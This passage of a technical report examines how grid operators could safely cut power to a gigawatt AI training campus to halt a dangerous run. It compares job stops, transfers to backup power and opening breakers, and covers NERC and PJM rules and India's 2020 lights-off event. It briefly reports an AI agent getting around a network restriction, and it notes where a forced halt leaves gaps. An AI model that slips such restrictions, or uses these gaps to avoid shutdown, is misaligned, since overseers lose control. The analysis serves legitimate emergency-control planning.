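| 0.8 to 0.9 pu | 2 seconds |
| 1.1 to 1.2 pu | 2 seconds |

Wang and colleagues explain that when voltage is between 0.8 and 0.9 pu, the site may reduce its power only in proportion to the fall in voltage. After the dip, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand.

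Each dip in July 2024 was short enough that a site covered by this rule would have had to ride through it. But the rule might not fully address sites that count dips and disconnect after several. Cheerla lists no ERCOT requirement for repeated disturbances, whereas the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed barring sites from disconnecting because of multiple reclosing dips.

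The high-voltage limits are the most useful part of NOGRR 282 for a deliberate cut. The rule sets no time limit for voltages between 0.9 and 1.1 pu, so neighboring sites should stay connected if a cut raises voltage to 1.07 pu, the peak in July 2024. Between 1.1 and 1.2 pu, they must stay connected for at least two seconds. That is long enough for automatic equipment to lower the voltage, but not for an operator who needs 30 seconds to switch on a reactor by hand. A cut at one campus is much less likely to make its neighbors disconnect if sites follow the rule and operators keep the voltage below 1.1 pu or bring it back down quickly.

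The rule covers how a connected site responds to grid voltage, but it does not limit how fast a site may be cut on purpose. An authority could therefore open the breakers at a fully compliant 1,000 MW campus, and the grid would lose all 1,000 MW at once.

A limit on ramp rates would be a separate requirement. Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, restricts large loads to changes of 20 MW per minute in normal operation. At that pace, New Carlisle's estimated 1,240 MW would take just over an hour to shut down. NERC's voluntary guideline for large loads also recommends that operators and sites establish possible controls on rapid load changes, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*.

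### Federal requirements

On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest Virginia loss, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for computational loads, meaning the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment. According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), NERC had to file both the standards and the rules for registering the companies responsible for these loads by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

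NERC was already working on both. The order turned its voluntary schedule into a federal requirement, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, justified the order by saying that data centers and cryptocurrency mines "have the potential to change their demand almost instantly."

Registration would matter for a planned cut because it would let NERC hold data-center companies directly responsible for meeting its standards. The Level 3 alert is addressed to grid companies, which then have to get the data from their customers. NERC's draft criteria in May covered sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV or above and have more than 1 MW of computing load, so every large AI campus would qualify.

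According to Cheerla, NERC's board adopted the first standards on October 26. That was about two months earlier than NERC had planned in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). One of the standards covers interconnection, studies and modeling data. The standards were not yet enforceable in November, when NERC and PJM sent FERC the proposals that Patel reported.

On November 16, PJM filed its proposal to keep data centers and other large computational loads connected during transmission disturbances. It wants to prevent a repeat of the July 2026 loss, according to a passage from the filing quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM also asked FERC that day to approve a faster process for connecting large loads. If FERC accepts both, more data centers could connect sooner, but they should be less likely to disconnect at the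 same time by accident.

### Objections from the data-center industry

The Data Center Coalition told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect what data-center equipment can and cannot do, and should not single out one industry. Savalia, the Amazon engineer, had raised a similar concern about existing equipment.

Companies also object to proving that their models are accurate. Cheerla describes a submission to Australian regulators arguing that it "may be infeasible" to validate data-center models to the standard required of generators. One developer explained that a site has no field data before it first receives power, and that laboratory tests cover individual converters rather than the whole facility. It can also be unclear whether the site's builder or its tenant is responsible for validation.

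NERC argues for treating these loads separately because grid companies have long experience with conventional loads but lacked adequate procedures for computational ones. Generators already have to meet comparable requirements. *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements*, a presentation by the energy-systems research group ESIG, argues for setting requirements for large loads soon, because applying them to existing sites later would be costly and difficult, as it was for wind and solar farms.

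At least one large data center has ridden through a deep voltage dip. Cheerla describes a site of about 200 MW that stayed connected when voltage at its main switchboard fell to 0.50 pu during a 0.4-second fault. Its current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, which kept its power roughly constant. The site used a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, so other sites may not be able to do the same.

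Wang and colleagues developed software that takes a ride-through rule and a model of a particular site's power system, then searches for a way to control the batteries and UPS systems that would satisfy the rule. If there is none, the software proves this for the model and calculates the smallest change in hardware or workload that would allow the site to comply. They tested it in simulations of a 200 MW data center. A regulator could use such a method to distinguish a technical limit from a reluctance to change settings, but only if the model matched the site.

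The objections are much weaker when applied to sharing information. An owner whose UPS systems cannot meet a new rule can still tell the grid operator the voltage at which they disconnect, which is what a planner needs to know about neighboring data centers.

### Which load models have been validated

Grid planners put such settings into models that simulate how a site will respond. To test a model properly, engineers should first fix all its settings and decide how much error is acceptable, then compare its prediction with a real disturbance that they did not use to build it. Cheerla found no model of a specific data center that had passed this test.

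He found only two comparisons between a standard model and measurements from real data-center disturbances. In the first, the typical model did not match the behavior of the 200 MW site that rode through the 0.50 pu dip. In the second, a university team used the model's default settings, and the error in simulated current was 112% for a deep dip and 22% for a shallow one. Fitting the settings separately to each event reduced the errors to 9% and 6.6%, but the team did not test whether settings fitted to one event could predict another.

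Under the Level 3 alert, planners are to use a model called PERC1, or one at least as capable. PERC1 represents the voltages at which a site stops drawing power and reconnects, the delays, and the ramp back to full load. Cheerla found no published study fitting it to a measured data-center event. With typical settings, a simulated site takes 13 to 23.5 seconds to regain 90% of its demand, so those settings can't represent a site that meets ERCOT's two-second deadline. NERC's modeling group was due to consider a successor, PERC2, in July.

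Even a site's own history can be hard to interpret. At one Virginia site, about 20% of the load dropped when voltage fell to 0.72 pu for 67 ms, but all of it dropped in a later dip to 0.75 pu that lasted 75 ms. The slightly longer duration might explain the difference, or the owner might have changed the settings in between.

A model used to plan a cut would need to predict how neighboring sites respond to high voltage and how each disconnection affects the next site. Cheerla lists high-voltage response among the features that standard models can't represent or haven't been tested on. He also warns that checking sites one at a time can't reproduce a chain of disconnections like the one in July 2026.

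His review is a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and utilities or manufacturers may have done private tests that it does not cover. But its conclusion fits the Level 2 responses and ERCOT's account of its own models, so planners should not rely on a single simulation to show that neighboring sites will stay connected.

They could instead simulate each cut twice, once with every neighbor staying on and once with every neighbor disconnecting. If the grid stays within its limits both times, the operator does not need to know the neighbors' settings precisely. If the grid stays within its limits only when the neighbors stay on, the operator has to find out more before the cut or make the cut smaller.

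Suppose a 1,000 MW campus is near other data centers drawing 1,500 MW, in the area from the earlier voltage example, where losing about 2,400 MW would raise voltage to 1.10 pu. Cutting the campus's load as planned would stay well below that level, but if all the neighboring data centers disconnected too, the total loss would be 2,500 MW. If tests had shown that 300 MW of the neighboring load stays connected at 1.10 pu, the worst-case loss would be 2,200 MW.

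## Choosing where to stop the power or the computing

How much load the grid loses also depends on where the authority intervenes. The operator can stop the training job, the site can transfer to its own backup supply, or the utility can open the breakers that feed the site. The training run may continue after a transfer or after the breakers open.

### Stopping the training job

A large training run uses tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing. Each GPU works on its own share of the data. Then all of them exchange results, and none can start the next round until the exchange finishes.

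Power demand follows the same rhythm. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows this pattern in measurements from racks of NVIDIA H100 servers during a large training run. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle during an exchange. The interval between drops ranges from a second or less to a few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Power also dips when the run saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure.

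*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80% nearly instantaneously, and that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. In the paper's example, a job on 50,000 GPUs falls from 35 MW to 7 MW. The 35 MW figure equals 700 watts per GPU, the rated maximum of an H100, so the example seems to leave out the other server equipment and the cooling.

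When the job ends, power drops as abruptly as it does during an exchange, but it doesn't come back. The surplus during an exchange lasts only moments, but after a final stop the governors and then the control room have to remove all of it. The public evidence for such a stop comes from racks and small test systems. Jensen and colleagues note that companies don't generally publish power traces of their largest training runs. There appears to be no public recording of a gigawatt campus ending such a run.

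Stopping the job also ends the repeated power swings, which can harm the grid. In the run that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to frequencies at which long transmission lines naturally oscillate. Faster swings can twist the shafts of nearby generators. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), a presentation for ERCOT, gives an example of a 100 MW generator that tolerates a continuous swing of only 1 MW because its shaft amplifies the swing tenfold.

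It is less clear how much damage such swings have done. In January 2019, an unstable unit at a Florida power plant swung by about 200 MW and set off oscillations. Choukse and colleagues say these caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues blame a 2019 disturbance on an oscillating load and say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. If both papers describe the Florida event, the power plant is a more likely cause than a load, because the oscillations stopped when operators took the unit out of service.

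#### Company-made pauses

OpenAI stopped training at the job level twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement-learning training, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it stopped a training run after an agent got around a network restriction, then paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company made both decisions itself, and neither required a power cut.

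A pause like this may barely change a site's demand, because the company can give the freed servers other work. The grid loses a large load only if the servers then sit idle or shut down.

### What still draws power after a stop

Idle servers and cooling still use electricity when computing stops. The New Carlisle campus has about 1,037 MW of computing hardware and an estimated total demand of 1,240 MW. If the power used by all of that hardware dropped by 80%, the grid would lose about 830 MW of load almost at once. A third of the site's demand would remain, with idle servers drawing about 210 MW and cooling and other overhead about 200 MW. With a 95% drop, the immediate loss would be about 985 MW and a fifth of the demand would remain.

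The overhead varies widely between sites. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry average of 1.56 for the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Google reports 1.09. These are averages over long periods, so the overhead's share in a given hour could be quite different. Dhakal and colleagues review a simulation of a 10 MW site at a peak operating point, in which the server room used about 85% of the power, and cooling and ventilation used about 15%. This is close to the ratio assumed for New Carlisle.

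Cooling demand falls more slowly than computing demand because the equipment and the building take time to cool down. The load on the grid would therefore drop sharply at first and then decline more gradually, probably over several minutes.

An idle server can quickly start work again. Meier and colleagues point out that AI training sites can start and stop training at a moment's notice, which makes their demand hard to predict. An authority that wanted a lasting halt would probably have the operator shut down the servers and then disconnect the site.

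### Slowing the fall

An operator can reduce power within milliseconds by throttling the chips, while rescheduling work or shutting down servers takes seconds to minutes, according to Xie, Cui and Wierman (2025), in *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through*. But throttling only slows a training run. Shutting down a few servers at a time may not reduce power gradually, because the remaining GPUs can stall while they wait for the missing ones.

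To end the run and still reduce demand gradually, the operator has to give the GPUs something else to do. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a power-smoothing feature with three main settings:

- a minimum power floor, below which the GPU's demand does not fall while the feature is active
- a stop delay, the time the GPU stays at that floor after its real work has ended
- ramp rates, in watts per second, for increases and decreases in power

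Choukse and colleagues tested the feature with a floor at 65% of the chip's rated power. When the test workload stopped, power dropped to the floor, stayed there for the length of the stop delay, and then declined at the programmed rate. The highest available floor is 90%, which would make the first drop much smaller. But keeping a floor that high throughout a training run raised energy use by 10.5% in a simulation based on the recorded H100 run.

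The same group wrote a program called Firefly, which starts matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity falls too low. It could hold a GPU at up to 100% of its rated power. After a training run ended, an operator could run a similar program on every server and then switch off one group of servers at a time.

This filler work does not advance the training run, so training can stop immediately while the site's load on the grid falls over minutes or hours. At Southern Company's limit of 20 MW per minute, New Carlisle's 830 MW drop would take about 41 minutes, and the filler work would use about 290 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $29,000, which is trivial for a site of that size.

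The drawback is that filler is hard to distinguish from training with a meter at the substation. An authority would need access to the servers or a trusted person on site to confirm that the run had ended. At a rented data center, the cloud provider can program the GB200 settings without going through the customer's software, while a program like Firefly requires close cooperation with the customer.

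#### Batteries as a buffer

A battery can also absorb the surplus when computing stops. The EasyRider system places one beside each rack of servers. When the rack's demand drops, the battery starts charging, so the rack and battery together draw nearly as much from the grid as before. Charging then tapers off. In tests on a 10 kW prototype, Jensen and colleagues kept changes in grid demand below 10% of rated power per second, including at the end of a training job. An 80% drop in demand took roughly 30 to 40 seconds to reach the grid in full.

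That would give governors time to respond, but it would still be fast for a control room. At 1,037 MW, 10% per second is about 100 MW per second, while a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 MW per minute, according to the paper. By the prototype's control equation, batteries across New Carlisle would need to absorb only about 2.3 MWh to smooth an 80% drop in this way. To hold the decline to 20 MW per minute, they would need to absorb the whole 290 MWh, about 125 times as much.

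Choukse and colleagues likewise conclude that storage large enough to cover the start and end of a run would probably not be worth its cost, because these events are rare. They recommend the GPU controls for long ramps and rack batteries for the frequent swings during training. Existing UPS batteries are a poor substitute because operators normally keep them almost full, which leaves little room to charge. EasyRider's battery stays about half charged for this reason.

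These controls are not yet standard on the grid. In January 2026 ERCOT was considering a strict "no oscillation / slow ramping" requirement for large loads, though Zhang and Rose said ERCOT still had to consider whether sites could meet it. Sites that complied would already have much of the equipment needed for a gentle stop.

NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, recommends ramp limits in megawatts per minute. It also recommends that sites announce planned step changes in demand and provide forecasts from seven days to five minutes ahead. An operator stopping a training run on government orders could use the same procedure to warn the control room.

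### Transferring the site to backup power

A transfer to backup power takes the whole load, including cooling, off the grid but lets the training run continue. Unlike the abrupt transfers in Virginia, a planned one can be gradual. Large data centers consist of modular blocks, so staff could start the generators and then transfer the blocks one at a time. If the generators can run in parallel with the grid, staff could instead raise the generators' output slowly, which would reduce the site's grid demand by the same amount. Either method depends on the operator, who controls the switchgear and the generators.

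The transfer to backup power could be the first step toward a halt. The utility could then open its breakers without disturbing the grid, because no power would be flowing through them. The authority would still have to shut down the generators or the computing, but doing so would no longer affect the grid. This order makes sense if the grid has little footroom and the run can safely continue for a while. If every minute of training is dangerous, it would be better to stop the job first and use filler work to maintain the demand.

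The load's return also needs planning. NERC warns that if the grid operator has had to shut down power plants to remove the surplus, there may not be enough generation when the sites come back. According to NVIDIA, generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. Leaving the utility's breakers open after the transfer prevents the load from returning automatically.

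### Opening the breakers

Opening the breakers is the fastest way to remove the load and gives the grid no time to adjust. A breaker opened on command should act within about 50 milliseconds of receiving the signal, about as quickly as the breakers that cleared the July 2026 fault in Virginia. The grid then loses all the load behind the breaker, including the cooling that a job-level stop would have left running. GPU power floors and rack batteries can't soften the drop because the open breaker disconnects them from the grid.

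Whether opening a breaker stops the computing depends on where the breaker is. Meier and colleagues describe a conventional Google data center, where transformers reduce the utility's supply to about 11 to 15 kilovolts. The backup generators connect at this level, and further transformers supply the server racks at around 400 volts. If the utility opens a breaker upstream of the generators, the generators can still power the servers. Opening the breakers between the generators and the racks would cut off both supplies and leave the servers with only the batteries closer to them. But those breakers are inside the site, so the authority would need the operator's staff or its own people in the building to open them.

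Some training sites may not have a UPS. A data center that serves customers continuously must avoid interruptions, but a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, so Meier and colleagues consider a UPS unnecessary for AI sites that save checkpoints. At a site without battery backup, opening the utility's breakers would stop the run within a few hundredths of a second, when the energy stored in the servers' power supplies ran out. The run would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the site had generators, staff could start them and resume training.

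#### Why steps may not stay separate

A utility can open the breakers feeding a campus one at a time, but a training run can make the first step much larger than planned. Suppose New Carlisle consisted of four equal buildings running a single job, with no UPS. Opening the breakers to one building would remove 310 MW. The GPUs in the other three would then wait for results that never arrived. If the electricity used for computing in those buildings fell by 80%, the grid would lose another 620 MW or so, bringing the total to about 930 MW, three times the planned amount.

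A UPS in the first building would prevent this by keeping the job running, as long as the network equipment also had power. GPU power floors in the other buildings would delay the second drop. Software that could quickly continue the run without the missing servers would bring some of the load back. A planner who didn't know which of these applied would need to assume that opening the first breaker could drop most of the computing load.

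Backup connections can cause the opposite problem. If a building has two grid feeds, its equipment may switch to the second when the first loses power. The grid then loses almost no load until the second feed's breaker also opens, and that feed has to carry more power in the meantime.

### How long on-site supply lasts

Norouzi and Morel (2026) note in *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* that UPS units have only limited battery reserves. As a rough industry rule of thumb, the batteries carry a data center for 5 to 15 minutes, and the fuel on site lasts one or two days. Sites differ widely, so an authority would need to know the battery capacity, fuel level and current load at the site in question. Most of the load that left the grid in Virginia in July 2024 ran on backup power for hours.

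Keeping a gigawatt site supplied with diesel would be difficult. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per hour for each megawatt it produces. Supplying New Carlisle's estimated 1,240 MW would take about 2 million gallons a day, or some 250 tanker trucks. An authority could stop those deliveries, but the run might continue until the tanks were empty. A site with enough gas turbines on a pipeline could keep operating indefinitely unless someone also shut off the gas.

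Operators can extend these times by using less power. If a site kept only half of its servers running, its fuel would last nearly twice as long. A smaller version of the training run might continue on the remaining servers, depending on how the operator had divided the model among the servers.

### With and without the operator's cooperation

An orderly shutdown followed by disconnection is the gentlest option for the grid. The data center operator would first tell the grid control room when the load will start to fall and how quickly. It would then end the training run and start filler work on the same servers. Staff would shut down the servers in groups while grid operators lowered generation at the same pace, then reduce cooling as the equipment's temperature fell. Finally, staff would prevent the backup generators from starting, and the utility would open the breakers with almost no load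 on them.

Each stage needs the operator's cooperation. Without it, the authority can choose only which utility breakers to open, in what order, and how long to wait between them. It can make the steps smaller where the wiring allows, but each step is still abrupt. It also can't be sure that the computing has stopped, and a hostile operator could change the site's demand between steps by restarting the run or moving buildings to backup power.

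An authority could still give the data center's operator a short deadline to begin an orderly shutdown before opening any breakers. The warning would give grid operators time to prepare, but it would also give the data center's operator time to copy the model elsewhere or start the generators. A forced cut is therefore most likely when the authority has the least control over how the load falls.

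The table compares the main options, with the load figures for New Carlisle.

| Method | Load the grid loses | Speed | Who acts | Does the computing stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the job and leave the servers idle | About 830–985 MW at first, then some of the cooling load | Fraction of a second, then minutes | Site operator or its customer | Yes, but it can restart quickly |
| Stop the job, run filler work, then disconnect | All 1,240 MW, gradually | About an hour at 20 MW per minute | Site operator, then utility | Yes, at the start of the ramp |
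| Transfer to backup in blocks | All 1,240 MW, in steps or along a ramp | Depends on the site's switchgear and generators | Site operator | No |
| Open all utility breakers, site has full backup | All 1,240 MW at once | Under 0.1 seconds | Utility | Only when batteries or fuel run out |
| Open all utility breakers, site has no backup | All 1,240 MW at once | Under 0.1 seconds | Utility | Yes, almost immediately |
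| Open utility breakers one at a time | Abrupt steps, possibly with a much larger first step | Under 0.1 seconds per breaker; the authority sets the intervals | Utility | Depends on backup power |

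## Planned mass reductions in India and the United States

No government appears to have deliberately taken gigawatts of data centers off a grid. But grid operators in India handled a much larger planned drop in demand in April 2020, when the government asked the whole country to turn off its lights. In the United States, grid operators received emergency powers in 2026 to switch data centers to the centers' own generators, and PJM has a written procedure for doing so.

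### India's lights-off event

On April 3, 2020, during India's coronavirus lockdown, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked people to turn off their lights for nine minutes at 9 p.m. on April 5 and light candles or lamps instead. The Power System Operation Corporation (POSOCO), which ran the national grid, had about 60 hours to prepare. Garg (2020), in *Power System Operator Demonstrates the Fine Art of Grid Management*, wrote that no grid operator had faced such a large swing in so little time. The drop in demand appears to be the largest on record that a government has requested.

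#### Forecasting the drop

*Role of hydro generation in Indian power grid* (Raju, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which POSOCO estimated India's lighting load. On the previous Sunday, demand had risen by 11,344 MW, from 101,207 MW just after 6 p.m. to 112,551 MW at 9 p.m., and POSOCO's engineers took this increase to be lighting.

They also counted about 171 million rural and 43 million urban households, and assumed 50 watts of lighting in each rural home and 100 watts in each urban one. They expected 80% of this load to switch off and divided the result by 0.9 to convert it to a figure for the whole grid. The published total is 12,452 MW, but these assumptions give about 11,450 MW. The figure for southern India accounts for nearly all of the difference. State control rooms' own estimates added up to 15,085 MW.

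POSOCO planned for a drop of 12,000 to 14,000 MW. It expected this load to fall within two to four minutes and to return just as quickly after the nine minutes.

#### Preparing the grid

POSOCO issued detailed instructions on the afternoon of April 4, after a conference call with the state control rooms and the major hydropower plants. The plants rehearsed that night and again the next morning, according to POSOCO's *Preliminary Report on Pan India Lights Switch Off Event* (2020). The government also tried to limit the drop in demand. Some social media posts urged people to switch off every appliance, so a minister clarified that only the lights should go off. WRI India's *Lights out at 9* adds that officials advised households to keep refrigerators, fans and air conditioners running.

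The plan relied mainly on hydropower, because water turbines can change their output much faster than coal plants. From 6:10 to 8 p.m., operators held hydropower back and met the evening peak with more coal and gas. They then lowered the output of other large plants and raised hydropower to 25,559 MW by 8:45 p.m., so that over a fifth of the country's supply came from plants that could cut output within minutes. Under the plan, hydro and gas plants could together reduce their output by 19,392 MW, comfortably more than the forecast drop.

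The plan also called for hydro plants to lower their governors' droop setting from 4–5% to 1–2% for the day. A given rise in frequency would then reduce their output two to five times as much as usual. Operators paused the software that normally selects the cheapest plants, synchronized the clocks at all generating stations and checked protective relays. Wind farms would disconnect if frequency went above 50.2 Hz (India's grid runs at 50 Hz).

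POSOCO identified seven points on the 765 kV network and nineteen on the 400 kV network where voltage might rise too high. By 8 p.m., operators had connected reactors wherever they expected to need them. They switched off capacitors in local networks and set STATCOMs and similar devices to hold voltage near its normal level. They also disconnected 220 to 240 lines operating at 400 kV or above and kept them out of service to hold voltage down.

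Power Minister R.K. Singh and his staff followed the event from the National Power Monitoring Centre, according to a government press release (PIB, 2020).

#### What happened

Demand began to fall at 8:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the planned start. By 9:10 it had dropped by 31,089 MW, or 27%, to about 85,800 MW. The average rate was about 1,240 MW per minute, equivalent to disconnecting a campus with New Carlisle's estimated demand every minute.

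Raju and colleagues attribute a smaller drop to the event itself. They compared the evening with the previous Sunday and concluded that the event really began at 8:55 and that demand fell by 27,452 MW in 15 minutes, or about 1,830 MW per minute. By either measure, demand fell by about twice as much as POSOCO had planned for.

Hydropower output fell by 17,543 MW and gas by 1,951 MW, which together almost exactly matched the footroom that POSOCO had counted on. The operators still had a surplus, so they also cut output from coal and other thermal plants by 6,992 MW and from wind farms by 2,007 MW. These figures leave about 2,600 MW of the drop in demand unexplained.

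India's grid frequency ranged from a low of 49.70 Hz at 8:49 p.m. to a high of 50.26 Hz at 9:08, according to Power Line's *When the Lights Went Off* (2020). *How Indian power engineers sailed the electric grid* explains that operators had deliberately let the frequency fall to leave more room for the rise. As a result, more than half of the 0.56 Hz swing was below 50 Hz, and the peak only slightly exceeded the 50.2 Hz upper limit that Power Line gives for India's grid code. Prayas, an Indian research group, cites POSOCO's report that there was no major incident.

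#### Why the grid coped with a bad forecast

Garg suggests several reasons for the low forecast. The household data were a year old, more homes had received electricity since then, and many customers had no meters. Many people probably also turned off more than their lights. Raju and colleagues suggest that the assumed lighting per home may have been half the true figure, but doubling it would raise the estimate to only about 25,000 MW.

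The error was manageable largely because the load fell gradually. POSOCO had expected a drop of 3,000 to 7,000 MW per minute, several times the average rate that evening. Total generation fell by at most 4,312 MW in one minute, and hydropower generation by at most 2,728 MW. If all 31,089 MW of load had disappeared within four minutes, cutting hydropower at that maximum rate could have offset only about a third of the loss in time.

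#### How demand returned

Demand recovered more slowly than it had fallen. It reached about 109,700 MW by 9:35 p.m. and leveled off near 114,400 MW at 10:10. Hydropower output rose from 8,016 to 19,012 MW in the first 17 minutes, while thermal plants came back gradually. Under the plan, hydro turbines had kept running at no more than 10% of their rating during the event, so they were ready to raise output again.

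POSOCO could not control when people turned their lights back on, whereas a utility could reconnect data centers one at a time.

### What India's experience can and can't show

The table compares the event with the accidental loss in Northern Virginia in July 2026.

| | India, April 2020 | Northern Virginia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | About 60 hours | None |
| Load lost | 31,089 MW | 3,800–4,100 MW |
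| Share of the operator's total load | 27% | About 4% |
| Duration of the drop | 25 minutes | Two abrupt steps, within about 90 seconds of the first fault |
| Peak above normal frequency | 0.26 Hz | 0.092 Hz |

India lost about eight times as much load, but its operators had an easier task in one respect because the load fell more slowly. At that evening's fastest rate, the load would have taken 17 seconds to fall by 1,240 MW. When a utility opens the breakers at a 1,240 MW campus, the load disappears in less than a tenth of a second. India's hydro plants together, at their fastest, would have needed about 27 seconds to lower their output by the same amount.

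India's method of reducing generation as demand falls therefore suits a gradual shutdown, for example when servers run filler work and then switch off in groups. For an abrupt cut, the same plants would have to lower their output beforehand or rely on their governors. PJM also has far less hydropower than India, so it would depend more on gas plants and batteries.

The drop in India was also spread over more than 200 million households. Regional reductions ranged from 18% of demand in the south to 47% in the northeast, but no single substation lost close to a gigawatt. POSOCO still had to disconnect hundreds of lines to control voltage. A cut at one campus would be much smaller in total, but it would concentrate the voltage problem in one place.

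In a data-center cut, the main uncertainty would be how neighboring sites respond, rather than the sites named in the order. In Virginia, the second wave increased the loss by 37%, and in India, the forecast was less than half the actual loss. In both cases, footroom equal to the expected loss would have been too small.

India's event is in one way a better guide to an AI emergency than Virginia's. The lockdown had closed many businesses, and demand just before the event was a third below February's peak of 174,625 MW. POSOCO therefore had to manage a large surplus on a lightly loaded grid, as operators might have to if an authority ordered a halt at night.

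An authority trying to stop a dangerous training run might not be able to wait 60 hours. But POSOCO did much of the physical work in the last three hours, when it shifted generation from hydropower to coal and back and connected the reactors. It spent most of the notice period on forecasts, coordination and rehearsals. Grid operators could do that preparation long before an emergency by writing a plan for each large site. When an order came, they would update the plan with the current load and list of running plants.

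*Power System Operator Demonstrates the Fine Art of Grid Management* also warns against repeating the exercise. Garg compared it to winning a battle and thought it unwise to send the operators into another. The grid had stayed stable, but the outcome could have been very different if people had responded faster to Modi's appeal.

### Emergency orders to use backup generators

The US government has prepared for data centers to leave the grid during a power shortage and run on their own generators. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run or electricity to be delivered in an emergency caused by a jump in demand or a shortage of electricity or equipment. In 2026 the Energy Department began applying this authority to backup generators at data centers and other large sites.

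The first orders came in January, during Winter Storm Fern, and covered ERCOT, PJM and two Duke Energy utilities in the Carolinas. Utility Dive reported that PJM's authority was extended until February 2. According to Bisnow, PJM and ERCOT did not ask data centers to start their generators during the storm or immediately afterward, because demand stayed below critical levels. It is unclear whether any sites in Duke's area switched to generators.

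Florida used backup generators that winter under separate orders. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) reports that more than 100 local entities, including grocery stores, supplied about 300 MW on February 2, an average of less than 3 MW each. This response shows that sites will act on such an order, but not how a grid would react if a gigawatt campus switched to backup power all at once.

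In May the department issued another order for PJM, during a heat wave when some power plants and transmission lines were out for maintenance, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). PJM then wrote a standing procedure for future orders and put it into effect on June 24.

#### PJM's warning and action

PJM (2026) sets out the procedure in Manual 13, its emergency operations manual. It has two stages, an "Emergency Use of Back-up Generators Warning" and an "Action" of the same name. When power supply is short across the region, the steps are:

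1. A day ahead, PJM issues an alert that supply may run short and notifies the Energy Department. It posts a notice that it may request a 202(c) order.
2. On the day, PJM calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand, appeals to the public to save electricity, and uses all available generation.
3. If this is not enough, PJM issues the warning and tells utilities how many megawatts of large load it expects to move to backup power. The utilities report how much can switch within 15 minutes.
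4. PJM issues the action over a conference line called the ALL-CALL. Utilities pass the instruction on to the sites, which have 15 minutes from the call to move to their own generators.

If there is still not enough power, PJM can order utilities to cut off ordinary customers. PJM calls on large loads in zones that are short of power before those in zones with a surplus. It follows a similar procedure for overloaded transmission lines, choosing sites by how much they would relieve the overload.

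In a draft dated June 4, PJM (2026) said that utilities could disconnect large loads remotely or send staff to open the equipment by hand. The adopted version drops this and has utilities pass instructions to the sites. One utility asked for a table of the megawatts available in each area, but PJM refused because it expected the figures to change with every event.

#### The orders of June 30 and July 14

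PJM requested its next order on June 27, ahead of a forecast heat wave. PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) defined large loads to include data centers and other sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at each connection. PJM asked the department to clarify that utilities could help bring backup generators online, including by disconnecting the sites from the grid.

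The Department of Energy granted an order on June 30 and extended it on July 3. The extension, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort before or during a level 3 energy emergency, when utilities may have to disconnect ordinary customers. PJM could call on utilities to carry out the order, but the text does not expressly authorize them to disconnect data centers. *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026) describes the June 30 order more broadly, as letting PJM direct utilities to curtail supply to large loads with backup generators.

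The extension exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers and water treatment plants. An order to cut power to AI sites might need similar exemptions.

PJM came close to using the June 30 order. On July 2, demand reached a preliminary record of 168,158 MW, while unexpected outages had taken 18,100 MW of generation offline. That evening PJM issued the warning for the Dominion zone and the neighboring BGE and PEPCO zones, meaning large sites should be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Hanson, who writes for the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst, reports that PJM did not issue the action.

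Another order on July 14 covered backup generators during a second heat wave. It expired at 11:59 p.m. on July 21, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The accidental transfer in Northern Virginia happened eight hours later and followed none of the steps in PJM's manual.

T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026) reported that the department gave the Southwest Power Pool similar authority on July 26.

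#### No rules on how fast sites leave

PJM sets no ramp rate for sites leaving the grid and no order for sites within the same zone to switch. Sites must transfer within 15 minutes, but they could all do so at the same moment and still comply. If 3,000 MW of load left evenly over the 15 minutes, generators would have to reduce output by 200 MW per minute. If every site waited until the end, PJM could lose 3,000 MW of load within seconds, about as much as in the first wave of July 2026.

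PJM has given more thought to how sites return to the grid. After a transmission emergency, its manual calls for restoring grid power "incrementally based on MW amount." The Department of Energy mentions a ramp only for the period after the emergency, when backup generators may take enough time for an "orderly ramp down."

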